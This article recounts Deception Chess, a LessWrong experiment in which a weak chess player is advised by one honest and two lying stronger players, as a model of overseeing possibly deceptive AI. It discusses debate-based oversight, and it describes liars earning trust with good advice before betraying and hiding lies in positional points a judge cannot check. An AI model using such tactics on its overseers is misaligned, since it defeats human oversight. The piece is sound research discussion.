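# Deception Chess: a weak player advised by one honest and two lying stronger players

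## The question behind the experiment and the rules of the game

Deception Chess is an informal experiment from late 2023 in which a weak chess player picks moves on the advice of three stronger players, two of whom secretly want that player to lose. Zane, a user of the forum LessWrong, organised it and completed only two games. The weak player won the first and lost the second.

The chess stood in for a problem in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. Some researchers hope to hand much of that work to AI systems. But a system that does not share people's goals has a reason to give bad advice about alignment, and it may know far more about the subject than the people who have to decide whether to follow that advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested on Facebook an easy way to get some evidence on whether people could still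 "have AI do their alignment homework". He proposed giving chess players advice from experts, with two out of every three experts lying, to see whether the players got better at chess.

Zane turned this into a concrete plan in a post titled "Lying to chess players for alignment". LessWrong's *Chess* page lists the post under 25 October 2023 and the write-up of the first game under 3 November.

Much depends on how far judging advice is easier than coming up with it. Alex A, the weak player in the first game, noted in *Deception Chess* (2023), Zane's write-up of that game, that OpenAI's plan for alignment assumed that evaluation is easier than generation. In chess, a player who would never have found a good move might still recognise it as good once an expert has explained it. One prospective participant doubted that this would work, because strong players justify their moves tactically, by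 concrete sequences that one can check move by move, and a casual player may not be able to follow them well enough to spot a liar. Zane replied that this was the point, because if the weak player cannot follow the experts' reasoning, then by analogy people who ask AI systems how to solve alignment cannot follow the systems' reasoning either.

### Two earlier proposals

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed a related method, "AI safety via debate", in 2018. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, meaning a way for a weaker judge to supervise a system that knows or can do more than the judge. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them said the more true and useful things. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a false answer has a weak spot somewhere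 and the opponent has every reason to show it to the judge. The proposal compared this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot judge a professional's move by looking at it but can see who wins when two professionals play on.

In 2020 James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy, Olle Häggström and Stuart Armstrong proposed a test using chess. A person plays against another person with advice from an AI oracle, a system that only gives advice. The oracle is randomly either friendly, and always tries to help the player win, or hostile, and always tries to make the player lose. Either way it plays far better than both humans. A hostile oracle would have to give advice that looks reasonable enough to follow but loses the game. The four expected that the machine-learning techniques behind existing chess programs could also produce such oracles.

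The player in the oracle game has nobody to contradict the oracle, so the main decision is whether to listen. In Deception Chess, the player always hears from one honest advisor and two liars. This is closer to debate, but a debate has two sides of equal size and ends in one verdict, while the chess player has to reach a verdict on every move and continue from the resulting position. Human advisors also needed no training, which is largely why Zane could report a finished game about two and a half weeks after Yudkowsky's suggestion.

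### Roles and playing strength

Player A, the weaker player, makes every move against Player B and must decide whose advice to trust. Three advisors, whom Zane called the Cs, are stronger than A and recommend moves and argue for them. One is honest and wants A to win, while the other two pretend to help but want A to lose. For the first game, somebody outside the group drew the advisors' roles at random and privately told each advisor their role.

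Zane wanted a B who would beat A every time and lose to the Cs every time. If A could beat B without help, a win would not show that the advice had helped. If the Cs could not beat B, A might trust the honest adviser and still lose. Zane first looked for a human to play B, which would have meant scheduling another person. A commenter pointed out that a weak computer program would work as well and would play at the same level every time, and Zane adopted the idea at once.

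Chess players measure strength by a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating minus one's own. Equal players expect 0.5. A player facing an opponent 400 points stronger expects 1/11, or about 0.09. One commenter imagined a novice as A, a B of about 1700 and Cs of about 2200. The 500 points between B and the Cs would give B about 0.05 a game, so the Cs would win nearly always.

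The participants in the first game were closer in skill than that. Zane put Alex at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation scale and the advisors at 1500 to 1600, and found it impossible to pick a B who would reliably beat Alex and reliably lose to the rest. Under the formula, an expected score of 0.9 requires a gap of about 380 points, so two such steps, from A to B and from B to the Cs, require about 760, slightly more than the group's range of about 700. An expected score of 0.99 at each step would require a gap of about 1,600 points between A and the advisors, roughly the distance from a casual player to a strong grandmaster.

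The commenter who gave the 1700 and 2200 figures also suggested playing test matches of A against B and B against the Cs before the real game. If the stronger side won something like nine games out of nine, the fairness of the time rules would matter little. The commenter estimated that extra thinking time might be worth 100 rating points, far less than 500.

A reader of the first game's write-up questioned whether B needed to be stronger than A at all. As far as the reader knew, that requirement came from Zane and had not been part of Yudkowsky's suggestion. Beating a weaker B would prove little, but losing to one would prove more than losing to a strong B, since A would have done better by ignoring the advisors. The reader proposed running both versions, perhaps without telling A which kind of B they were facing. This seems right, because A should expect to lose to a stronger B even without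 advisors. A loss in that version can show that the advice failed to help, but it is poor evidence that the advice did harm.

Players record a move by writing a capital letter for the piece (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight, no letter for a pawn) and then the square it goes to, with columns lettered a to h and rows numbered 1 to 8. "21. Qd5" means that White's 21st move put the queen on d5, and "17... b6" means that Black's 17th move put a pawn on b6. An x marks a capture, a plus sign marks a check, and O-O marks castling, which moves the king and a rook in one turn.

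### What Player A can infer from agreement

Two of the three advisors are deceptive, so A cannot rely on a majority vote. If two advisors back the same move, they may be the two deceptive ones, or the honest one and a deceptive one who is giving good advice for the moment.

In *Deception chess*, a Chess.com thread where LordWilmgaddark was looking for more participants, a reader argued the opposite, that any move backed by two advisors should be wrong. That would follow if the deceptive advisors always recommended bad moves and the honest advisor never did. LordWilmgaddark answered that the deceptive advisors can give good advice early on to gain A's trust and save their bad advice for a move that matters, and that the three advisors will sometimes recommend three different moves.

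When two advisors back one move and the third backs another, A can infer very little from the split without some idea of the liars' strategy. If A knew nothing about how liars behave and assumed each advisor was equally likely to be the lone dissenter, A would expect the honest advisor to be in the pair two times out of three. But the deceptive advisors choose when to agree, and if they notice A siding with the pair, they can both back the same bad move.

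When all three advisors support a move, the honest one is among them. Alex counted such agreement as a strong signal. It is useful because the honest advisor is a much better player than A, but the other two votes add no confirmation. A deceptive advisor who sees the honest one making a mistake should agree with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the honest advisor recommends a sound move 90% of the time, and the other two agree with half of the sound moves and all of the unsound ones. Out of 100 recommendations, all three then agree on 45 sound moves and 10 unsound ones. A unanimous move is therefore sound about 82% of the time, compared with 90% for the honest advisor's recommendations overall.

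Scientific American's *Byzantine Bettors* is a puzzle with a similar cast. Three advisors, only one of whom always tells the truth, advise somebody who has $100 and three bets, each of which pays as much as the stake. This person can do rather well:

- When all three advisors agree, stake everything.
- When they split two against one, stake a third of the money on the side of the two. If they turn out wrong, the third advisor must be the truth-teller, and from then on the bettor can stake everything on that advisor's word.
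- If the two turn out right, only they are still candidates. Stake everything when they agree and nothing when they differ, because the result of that bet will expose the one who was wrong.

Working through the cases shows a final total of at least $266.67, whatever the liars do. The method needs a truth-teller who is never mistaken and a result after every bet. Player A has neither, because the honest advisor is a human with a middling rating, and a bad move may show its effects only many moves later, when several other decisions have made it hard to tell who was to blame.

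An honest advisor who knows the setup knows that both of the others are lying, while a deceptive advisor knows that one of the others is honest and one is lying, but not which is which. Zane preferred to keep the deceptive advisors from knowing who their ally was and to avoid explicit coordination, reasoning that real AI systems probably could not read each other's source code and might not be in contact at all. This makes the deceptive advisors' job harder, because one of them may attack a bad suggestion without knowing it came from an ally, or support the honest advisor's move, thinking it is a trap.

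### Why chess, and why no engines

Some commenters questioned the choice of chess because both players see the whole board and there are no dice, whereas real decisions involve luck and hidden information. One thought that poker or backgammon would be a better model and make it easier for the deceptive advisors to fool A. The reply was that the experiment needs three levels of player, each reliably beating the one below, and luck makes that harder to achieve. Another commenter cited figures for how often a player beats someone one standard deviation weaker: 83.3% in Go, 72.9% in chess and only 53.6% in backgammon. Backgammon would need many more games to give a clear result, and A might become competent at it before the series was over. Zane added that chess has the practical advantage of many skilled players at every level, but he agreed that a game with luck or hidden information could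 be a bit more realistic.

Zane also barred the advisors from using chess engines, programs that evaluate positions and find strong moves. The advisors were supposed to tell A their own reasoning, or a lie presented as their own reasoning. A volunteer rated about 2200 on the chess site Lichess objected that a player with an engine can still explain a move, and that engines would bring the game closer to advice from a superintelligence. The deceptive advisors could set much deeper traps and the honest advisor could find convincing refutations, so the volunteer was unsure which side would gain. Zane replied that such explanations are guesses about why the engine rates a move highly. For a tactical move, looking a few moves ahead may be enough to recover the real reason. For a positional move, one that rests on long-term features of the position, the advisor would sometimes have to make up a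 reason.

After the first game another commenter argued that giving everybody engines would favour the honest advisor. Ordinary engines look for good moves, and building one that finds plausible bad moves would take extra work. Engines would also let advisors give more detail. In the commenter's experience with board games about lying, detail helps the truthful side, because made-up details take effort and can contradict each other. Giving engines only to the deceptive advisors would let them win easily. Somebody else suggested letting each advisor consult an engine three times per game. A deceptive advisor could save the consultations for the moment of betrayal, and the honest advisor would not know when that moment had come. Nobody tried any of this in the two games. The ban on engines makes the skill gap smaller than it could have been, and a large skill gap is what makes people worry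 about AI advice.

### Playing the game out in conversation

The most serious dispute was about whether A could test the advisors. One commenter noted that, given enough time, A could have the advisors play full games against each other on every turn and copy the move of whoever won most. A liar could win those games only by playing well, so A would get good moves without knowing who was honest. Another proposal was a prediction market in which the advisors would bet on the value of a position, with the bets settled by playing it out, so that liars would run out of money.

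Zane refused both. Nobody can try an alignment plan in a faraway galaxy, check whether the galaxy survives and then decide what to do on Earth, so the chess should have no trial run either. Zane would have allowed A to consult a market of other inexperienced players about who was lying, since a real decision-maker could do the same, but somebody would use an engine to cheat and make the market unrealistically accurate. The commenter proposed restricting the market to the advisors. Zane objected that A would again need a trial run, because the liars wouldn't lose any money without one.

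The commenter then pointed out that a ban on test games is very hard to enforce. Suppose one advisor defends Rd4 by saying that if a knight takes the rook, Qd6 wins. A second advisor replies that Qd6 does not win, because Bf7 breaks up the attack. These two have just played two moves for each side. They will play more if they keep arguing, and there is no clear boundary between such a discussion and a full game. A reader of the first game's write-up likewise said that with enough time the advisors can basically play the game out. The reader also thought it unrepresentative that A can learn whom to trust from how earlier suggestions turned out, and proposed having A decide on a single move instead.

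Zane granted that this was "a bit of an issue". He thought advisors in the real world would also argue with each other, but the world is complicated enough that their argument would remain very different from the event itself. In chess it does not, so the analogy is weakest where it matters most. Zane's reason for forbidding trials is sound, but A can recover part of what the rule forbids by listening to two advisors argue. So if A wins, it may be partly because claims about chess can be checked by playing moves, and that advantage would not carry over to alignment. How much it helps depends on A's skill. A fair club player can follow an argument several moves deep, while a beginner may get lost after one or two and have to trust whoever sounds more sensible.

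To fix this, the commenter suggested letting each advisor send one recommendation and perhaps answer one question from A. Zane was open to that, or to a clock short enough to stop the arguments from getting far. But a short clock hurts A as well. Another commenter wanted A to have plenty of time, because a player who fails for lack of time is less interesting than one who has thought it through and still trusts the wrong person. Zane had considered four hours a side, or four minutes per move for the advisors to write and another four for A to decide. The first game was a trial run with a limit of three hours in a single sitting, and all four people could talk to each other in a shared chat.

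## The first game: the player won but trusted the wrong advisor

Alex A played White against Komodo 12, a chess program on the site Chess.com. Zane was the honest advisor, and two other LessWrong users, aphyer and AdamYedidia (Adam), were the deceptive ones. The four talked on the chat service Discord, where Alex posted a screenshot after each move. They used about two and a half of the three hours allowed. Komodo moved within seconds, so they spent nearly all of that time discussing White's moves.

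Chess.com gave Komodo a rating of 1600, but Zane thought the site overrated its programs. He guessed that Komodo would rate 1200 to 1300 on the US Chess Federation scale, between Alex's 800 to 900 and the advisors' 1500 to 1600. The original call for volunteers, *Lying to chess players for alignment*, had asked for beginners to take Alex's role if possible. Alex was stronger than a beginner, but these four were the only people free at the same time.

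### Good advice from the liars

Both deceptive advisors knew the opening better than Zane did. They did not want to give themselves away early, so they suggested good moves. Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex later in the game.

On move 6 the liars recommended the usual move, a bishop check on b5. Zane preferred 6. d3, which tries to keep an extra pawn, and Alex followed Zane. A move later Adam recommended the bishop check again, but the group found it too risky and settled on 7. f3. Adam later suspected that this suggestion had made Alex distrust him, although the check was a good move, which a chess engine rates about equal to 7. f3.

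White was still a pawn ahead on move 17, when Adam suggested pushing a pawn to d6. Hardly anybody objected. Zane considered two replies, both fine for White, but missed the one Komodo chose, 17... b6, which attacked White's bishop on c5. According to the engine, White should then have retreated the bishop and let the pawn go. Zane recommended pushing the pawn again, to d7, and Alex did. Three black pieces were soon attacking it, and Black captured it on move 23. White won another pawn in return two moves later. *Deception Chess* calls 17. d6 White's first big mistake, and Alex played it because the honest advisor had not seen the problem either.

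### An invented danger that was real

On move 21 Alex had to choose between two squares for the queen. Zane and Adam favoured 21. Qd5, in the middle of the board. Aphyer also thought this was clearly the best move and argued against it for that reason, inventing a danger that the queen could get trapped and warning that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex believed Aphyer and played the more passive 21. Qd3.

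The players checked the game with an engine and found that the danger was real. One line is 21. Qd5 Be3+ 22. Kh1 Bd4. The black bishop and White's own pawns on c4 and e4 then block the queen's retreat, and Black protects the pawns on c5 and e5 on either side of it. Aphyer had gained Alex's trust by saving him from what could have been a losing blunder.

Alex was right to go against two of his three advisors here, including the honest one, but the reason he had been given was meant as a lie and only happened to be true. He said he was avoiding anything that looked risky, even when the advisors strongly recommended it. That habit protects a player from some traps, but it also makes it easy for a liar to steer him away from good moves by making them sound dangerous, which aphyer was trying to do.

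### A bad move that a liar cannot take back

Around move 28 Adam began recommending Kh1, a quiet king move. Everybody else thought it was terrible, but he kept recommending it until it became a running joke. AdamYedidia later explained in a comment that he felt unable to drop it because nobody had shown a concrete sequence that refuted it, and giving in without one would have looked dishonest. An honest advisor knows that the other two are lying, so their objections should not change that advisor's mind, and Player A is too weak at chess for A's opinion to matter much. A tactical mistake is easier to withdraw, since an honest advisor can also overlook a capture and admit it when somebody points it out.

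Another reader suggested that an honest advisor could stand by the recommendation and still name an acceptable second choice for a player who did not want to follow it. A liar could easily say the same thing, so Adam was probably less stuck than he felt. Adam doubted that it mattered much, since Alex had almost no trust in him by then. For Player A, an advisor's stubbornness about a positional move is therefore weak evidence of honesty or lying.

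### A good move that looked like a trap

On move 30, Zane favored a sound pawn push to f7, which would attack Black's king and queen at once. Black would have to capture the pawn to save the queen, and White could then exchange queens and rooks to reach an ending with a bishop and six pawns against a bishop and five. Zane thought this simply won for White, but the others saw the push as a suspicious sacrifice, and Alex played 30. Qc6 instead.

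A player at Alex's level could perhaps have checked the exchanges, because Black had so few choices. But whether the resulting endgame is a win is a positional judgement, and Alex would have had to take Zane's word for it.

Refusing the move did not hurt Alex in the end, though a stronger opponent might not have given him a second chance. One move later he pushed the pawn to f7, which now won Black's queen for a rook and the pawn. (The write-up gives Black's 33rd move as Rxd7, but only Rxf7+ fits the position.) Something similar had happened on move 27, when only Zane wanted Qf3 and Alex played it a move later.

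Zane wondered afterwards whether being less straightforward would have been better. Trying to make Alex win is a different aim from telling Alex everything the advisor believes, and an advisor who only wanted the win might have kept quiet about moves like f7. Zane also thought that holding back like this would be very risky, and doubted being able to do it successfully.

A commenter proposed that the honest advisor openly tell the player which move seems best, admit that it looks suspicious, and recommend a different one in case the advisor is lying. This seems better than silence. Alex would lose only the difference in quality between the two moves, and would also learn something about the position. A liar could copy the wording, but would still have to offer a second move that looks safe to Alex, which leaves fewer possible traps. The method fails when the only good move is the suspicious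 one, because Alex then has to decide whether to trust the explanation.

### Why Alex could win and still guess wrong

By the last moves, White had a queen and six pawns against Black's rook and four pawns. Adam admitted that he was a liar and resigned. Zane wanted to hear everybody's guesses before the other liar was revealed, so aphyer resigned in a private message and Zane told Alex only that the other liar had resigned too. Alex put 70% on aphyer being the honest advisor. With Adam ruled out, a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right. Adam, who also had two candidates because he knew his own role, was 90% sure that the honest advisor was Zane.

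Alex had put little effort into finding out who was honest and had focused on judging the moves. He believed that every move he made had the support of at least one advisor, and he took agreement among all three as a strong signal. He remembered who had recommended a move when it left him in a particularly bad position, as with 17. d6, but he didn't test the advisors. This strategy can work even if he is wrong about who is honest, because one of the three recommendations always comes from the honest advisor and Alex only has to recognise a decent move among them. When the liars also recommend good moves, it hardly matters whom he believes.

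Judging the advisors by their results would not have helped Alex much either. Zane missed 17... b6, recommended the wrong response to it, and then recommended the queen move that could have lost the game. Aphyer had warned against the queen move. Someone scoring them on these moments would have ranked aphyer higher, as Alex did. An honest advisor of middling strength makes mistakes, and so can look worse than a liar who avoids visible mistakes to build trust.

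Alex acted on his trust in aphyer during the game. Aphyer recalled a move for which Adam and Zane both recommended the same option. Aphyer said that option was fine but mentioned another that might also work, and Alex played it without telling anyone or asking the other two about it. Alex's wrong guess did no harm because the game ended before aphyer took advantage of it. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough to sabotage him.

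### How much one win is worth

On Zane's estimates Alex was 300 to 500 rating points weaker than Komodo. The rating formula turns that into the score he could expect without help:

| Alex's rating deficit | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 300 points | about 15% |
| 400 points | about 9% |
| 500 points | about 5% |

A player of the advisors' strength, about 300 points above Komodo, would expect to score 85% against it. If we treat these expected scores as chances of winning, a win was about nine times as likely with Alex playing at the advisors' level as with worthless advice. For a single game, that would be fairly strong evidence that the advice helped.

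But the ratings are guesses. Zane called the players' figures very rough, and he subtracted 300 to 400 points from Komodo's official rating by feel. Adam had given his own rating as about 1700 on Lichess, which uses yet another scale. Nobody had Alex play Komodo without advice first, which would have been the simplest check.

The game also suggests that Komodo was weaker than Zane estimated. Aphyer counted one and a half pawns that it gave away for no reason in the opening, and thought that after move 25 it played as if it had more or less given up. On move 28 it left a pawn where White could take it for free, and it made another simple mistake on the next move. If it really played at a 900 level, Alex, at 850, would be expected to score about 43% without advice and an advisor about 98%, so the win would be only a little more than twice as likely with good advice as with useless advice.

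The liars mostly told Alex the truth for the first half of the game, so even a reliable estimate of Komodo's strength wouldn't show how much deception he had to deal with. The win shows that a player can do well with three stronger advisors who are usually sincere, but it shows much less about what happens once two of them start deceiving him. Aphyer had expected a longer game and waited too long to start. Adam started earlier, which aphyer thought worked better, but Alex stopped trusting Adam as a result.

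Zane still said the result was a reason to be more hopeful, but listed reasons it might not carry over to AI. The skill gap was smaller than Zane had wanted, and the effect might vanish if the gap were as wide as that between a beginner and Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Time was short. A hostile AI would probably not correct another one's mistake by accident, as aphyer did on move 21. An AI that advises people on alignment would also have many more chances to deceive them than the one or two in this game, and a single success might be enough.

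The last of these worries seems to me the hardest to answer, because the risk accumulates over repeated attempts. A player with a hypothetical 90% chance of seeing through each attempted betrayal would have only about a 12% chance of surviving 20 independent attempts.

### Whether judging advice is easier than producing it

Alex based his main conclusion on how the game had felt. The advisors kept recommending moves that he recognised as good but would not have considered himself, and he could tell that he was playing better than usual. He found comparing the positions that different moves led to much easier than finding the best move himself.

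The assumption he had in mind comes from OpenAI's plan for alignment, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). In it, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. They therefore expected human researchers to spend more and more of their effort reviewing research done by AI systems. Leike defended the claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that spectators can follow sports they could never play well, and that in chess they can see who is ahead from the pieces and the position, though he added that judging a position well can be hard. He also pointed to a large AI conference, where a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, and where two committees still agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject.

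Alex's experience fits this. It also resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses that difference to explain why language models are often better at verifying answers than at producing them.

However, Leike named two limits to the claim, and both apply to Deception Chess. Evaluation may become much harder when someone has designed the thing being evaluated to fool the evaluator. His example was training code in which a malicious system secretly controls the source of randomness and uses it to plant a flaw that a reviewer unfamiliar with the trick would miss. He also left open how much easier evaluation is when the evaluator gets no feedback from the world, for example if a reviewer has to approve a program without running it. Alex likewise had to approve moves before seeing their results.

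The critical moments of the game support the claim less than Alex's general impression does. He accepted 17. d6, which was bad, and rejected 30. f7, which Zane thought was winning. On move 21 he chose correctly, but only because he believed a warning that aphyer had made up. The write-up focuses on the difficult moments, and recognising a good suggestion probably did help him on many ordinary moves, but a liar who can choose when to give bad advice will do it at a difficult moment.

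Alex thought the result would probably not hold with a larger gap in ability, and claimed only that the game gave no grounds for rejecting OpenAI's assumption. He was more interested in developing techniques for telling good advice from bad, since small experiments like this give quick feedback. How well people can tell the two apart may also depend on the kind of advice. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a later essay on handing this work to AI systems, argues that some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others, and that people should be most optimistic about automating those.

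### How hard it was to lie

Aphyer said this performance was so bad that we can learn little from the game about what a superhuman AI could do. But Aphyer did think the game demonstrated how difficult this kind of deception is, and also thought humans may be specialised for it. If AI systems surpass humans gradually, one skill at a time, superhuman social deception might plausibly be among the last to arrive.

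The game only partly supports this. Aphyer's social deception went very well. Alex came to trust a liar more than the honest advisor, and even acted on a casual remark without consulting anybody. But aphyer failed at the chess, misreading the position on move 21 and misjudging how long Komodo would last. A system far stronger than the players would be unlikely to make either mistake, even if it was no more persuasive than aphyer.

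Later evidence from language models on the forecast is mixed. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rewrote truthful and deceptive accounts to fool a trained classifier. The model almost entirely failed to make truthful accounts sound deceptive, which people did better, but it was better and more efficient than people at making deceptive accounts sound truthful. A deceptive advisor mostly needs to make deception sound truthful, so the forecast looks too reassuring there. But the target was a program, and rewriting an account is a much smaller task than playing a role for two and a half hours with someone who can ask questions.

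Games about lying come closer to that, though they make it hard to compare people with machines. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a study of the party game Mafia, notes that one earlier test rated language models only against each other, so its ratings don't show how the models compare with people. Another had people and models play together but made everyone speak in turns, which may have helped the models. The paper instead has a language model read transcripts of human games and of games between models and guess who the liars are, so that the same detector judges both.

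## The second game: a beginner lost

Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess, was Player A in the second game. Conor Bekaert was the honest advisor, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were the deceptive ones. Max played Black against Komodo 10, which Chess.com rates at 1400, or 200 points below the program Alex had beaten. The group again talked on Discord and had three hours, of which they used a little over two.

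Zane published the result by early January 2024, and probably no earlier than late November 2023. The earlier limit is based on Richard Willis's post *AI debate*, listed on LessWrong under 22 November, which refers readers only to the original proposal and the first game.

This line-up came closer to Zane's original plan than the first one had. A beginner playing alone would probably have lost to Komodo 10. The advisors were all rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com, 500 points above the program, so the rating formula gives each of them an expected score of about 95% against it. Zane thought the program's rating was somewhat inflated, in which case the true figure would be higher.

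### Ahead until move 22

Max had trouble with chess notation from the start. On move 2 the advisors were suggesting 2... c5 or 2... Nc6, but he played 2... Bf5, apparently because he had misunderstood them. It was an ordinary developing move and did no harm. On move 5 Komodo pushed a pawn to g4, where nothing protected it. Blake, one of the two liars, encouraged Max to take it. This was good advice, like the liars' early advice in the first game.

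Conor won some of the arguments that followed and lost others. He wanted to exchange bishops on move 10, but the group settled on a pawn push. On move 14 Blake and Henri wanted to attack White's pawn on h4 immediately, but Conor persuaded Max to bring out a bishop first.

The advisors suggested 15... h6, but Max got the notation wrong again and played 15... g6. A pawn on h6 would have guarded g5. Without it, White could safely move the queen to g5 two moves later and offer to exchange queens.

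Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens. Max was a pawn ahead, and players who are ahead usually like to exchange pieces because the opponent then has fewer ways to fight back. Blake and Henri preferred 17... Ng4, which put a knight between the two queens, and Max followed their advice. The move did not lose anything by itself, and the knight later did a lot of damage to White after Komodo made a mistake on move 20. But both queens stayed on the board, and Max later lost his, which decided the game.

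Max took Conor's advice on the next move, 18... f6. On move 19 the advisors argued about whether to attack a rook immediately with 19... Nh2, and Max captured a pawn instead. Komodo then made a mistake, 20. f3, which let Max's knight reach e3 and then take a pawn on c2 with check. Max had now won three pawns without losing any, and his knight was also attacking the rook on a1.

### The wrong capture first

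After White's 22nd move, Kd1, the two queens stood side by side, White's on f2 and Max's on g2. Either could take the other, and it was Max's turn. A rook protected White's queen, but nothing protected Max's because the knight guarding it had just moved to c2.

Blake suggested taking the rook on a1. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the group felt short of time. Max took the rook at once, and White then took his queen.

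On the board, Max could have had the rook and kept the balance in queens by capturing in the other order. After 22... Qxf2, White has to recapture with 23. Rxf2, and Black plays 23... Nxa1. If White uses move 23 to take the knight instead, Black is simply a queen ahead. The usual point values (queen 9, rook 5, knight or bishop 3, pawn 1) show the difference:

| Line | White's total | Black's total |
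|---|---|---|
| 22... Nxa1 23. Qxg2 (played) | 22 | 21 |
| 22... Qxf2 23. Rxf2 Nxa1 | 13 | 21 |

The knight has no safe way out of the corner in either line. If White eventually captures it, Black trails 22 to 18 in the first line but still leads 18 to 13 in the second. In the game, the knight never moved again. White's queen and rook chased Max's king across the board, and a pawn gave checkmate on move 34.

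Komodo was stronger than Max, so the loss alone is poor evidence that the advice did harm. The moves are better evidence. Max had a winning position, and Blake, a liar, recommended the move that threw it away, while the honest advisor objected. But a beginner may well take a free rook without encouragement, so Blake may only have confirmed a mistake that Max was about to make.

One commenter thought most chess programs make the liars' job too hard because they don't set traps, so the liars have to talk the player into an active mistake. Against a trickier opponent, they could just let the player fall into a trap. The commenter suggested a human opponent or a program trained specifically against humans, such as an easier version of LeelaQueenOdds, which starts the game without its queen. On move 22, though, the position against Komodo already contained a trap, by design or by chance, and Blake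 only had to point out the bait to the player.

### Time pressure with time to spare

Zane blamed the loss mainly on lack of time. Max often felt unable to think for long because he was afraid of running out of time later, and Blake took advantage of this.

But the players used only a little over two of their three hours, so most of an hour was left at the end, and even more on move 22. Max made 33 moves, and three hours would have allowed nearly five and a half minutes for each. He could not have known the game would be that short, since a game can easily last 60 moves, and a beginner has little idea which moves deserve the time. A fixed allowance for each move, which Zane had considered before the first game, would have removed this worry.

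Some readers wanted shorter games. One asked why the games needed three hours and guessed that four to six games of 20 to 30 minutes would teach more than one two-hour game. The reply was that the advisors need time to write, the player needs time to weigh their advice, and they discuss it back and forth, which can't all be done in under a minute per move. Over 33 moves, a 20-minute limit allows about 36 seconds per move.

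The reader answered that players would adapt. With 90 minutes, a player could consult every advisor on every move and ask follow-up questions. With 20 minutes, the player might consult them only at critical moments, and the advisors would adjust their arguments accordingly. The reader said this was a guess made after five minutes' thought and acknowledged that time pressure might make the debates meaningless.

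More games would help, since two results are very little evidence. But a player who consults the advisors only at critical moments has to recognise those moments, and Max's decision on move 22 looked easy. A very short limit would therefore test whether the player notices danger much more than whether the player can judge an argument about it.

### Counting one liar instead of two

Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake was lying, but he had not realised there were supposed to be two liars. When Zane told him, he named Henri as the second, with 90% confidence. He was right, though he had only two advisers left to choose from.

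Max lost, but he identified the liars better than Alex, who won while trusting the wrong advisor. Max had an advantage, however, because he guessed after the losing move, which Blake had recommended and Conor had opposed. Henri had also sided with Blake on moves 14 and 17. Zane did not say when Max became sure about Blake, but if it was only after move 22, it was too late to help him.

Max mistakenly thought that only one advisor was lying, which would mean that any two who agreed included at least one honest advisor. Because there were actually two liars, both could be lying. Before hearing any advice, Max would have given each advisor a 2/3 chance of being honest, when the correct probability was 1/3. If he had decided that Blake was the only liar, he would have had to conclude that Henri and Conor were both honest, although only one of them was.

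Believing that only one adviser was lying could have mattered on move 17, when Blake and Henri both backed the knight move against Conor's exchange of queens. Someone who believed this would assume that at least one of the two was honest, when both were lying. The belief could also have made Conor harder to trust, because a lone dissenter is a natural suspect when only one person is lying.

The misunderstanding explains much less about move 22. Zane recorded one advisor for the capture and one against, and did not mention Henri's view, so Max could not settle the disagreement by counting advisors.

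### What an advisor can explain to a beginner

Zane was more worried by the skill gap. The deceptive advisors seemed to have a much greater advantage than in the first game. The advisors could hardly discuss lines with Max more than one or two moves deep. They had to talk about general strategic ideas instead, and Conor found it harder to show why his suggestions were better than those of the deceptive advisors.

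At move 17, for example, an advisor could defend either move with sound general advice, such as "exchange pieces when you are ahead" or "keep your queen when you are attacking". Which principle applies depends on what happens over the next several moves, and a beginner cannot follow those. Alex could at least compare the positions that different moves led to, while Max would have had to choose between two sensible-sounding rules.

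One commenter concluded that debate is not a good safety technique. The commenter argued that when the difference in ability is too great, the human judge can follow only general principles. Both sides can appeal to those principles, but the right answer depends on details that the judge cannot make out.

Supporters of debate answer that the judge does not need to follow the whole subject, because the honest side can keep narrowing the disagreement until it reaches one small claim that the judge can check. Move 22 was almost ideal for this. The only argument against taking the rook was that White's queen could then take Max's queen, and somebody who has just learned the rules can check that. Zane's account does not include Conor's exact words, so Conor may have called the move a blunder without pointing to the queen. Either way, Max was able to see this blunder, and haste explains it better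 than the skill gap does.

The commenter's objection applies better to positional disagreements, such as the one on move 17, which may not be settled by anything so short. An honest advisor could keep giving reasons, but each would take more chess knowledge to check. A liar who understands this will prefer to lie about positional matters and save tactical lies for when the player is in a hurry.

### Were the confusion and haste part of the test?

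Zane warned that the trouble with notation and rules, along with the short time limit, had confounded the result, since these, rather than the deception, might have caused the loss. A commenter objected that these were not confounders, because people who take alignment advice from AI systems will also be confused and will not have time to work everything out for themselves, and that the experiment was supposed to include these conditions.

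Another LessWrong user, Bezzi, accepted the point about time but not the one about notation. Bezzi argued that most legal moves are terrible in nearly every chess position, so a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would probably lose even if every advisor were honest.

The first commenter replied that people make errors in Python code and basic algebra all the time, and that such errors could ruin an alignment project even if all its advisors were trustworthy. Preventing these errors is the advisors' job, so an experiment should test how well experts can anticipate the mistakes of somebody who knows far less than they do.

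Bezzi still wanted some minimum skill. To Bezzi, giving this task to somebody who does not know the rules of chess seemed like giving a difficult programming task to a grandmother who has never written code, and nobody will put her in charge of aligning an advanced AI. The commenter thought that people today might understand the skills needed for that work about as well as the grandmother understands Python. Giving her the programming task, with some honest and some dishonest AI advisors, might even be a better experiment than chess.

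Zane agreed with Bezzi about the notation. The confusion was accidental, and Zane did not think it matched the real situation well, because people will be unsure which actions achieve their goal but fairly clear about the goal itself. Zane conceded that the short time limit was part of the design, so "confounder" was not quite the right word for it.

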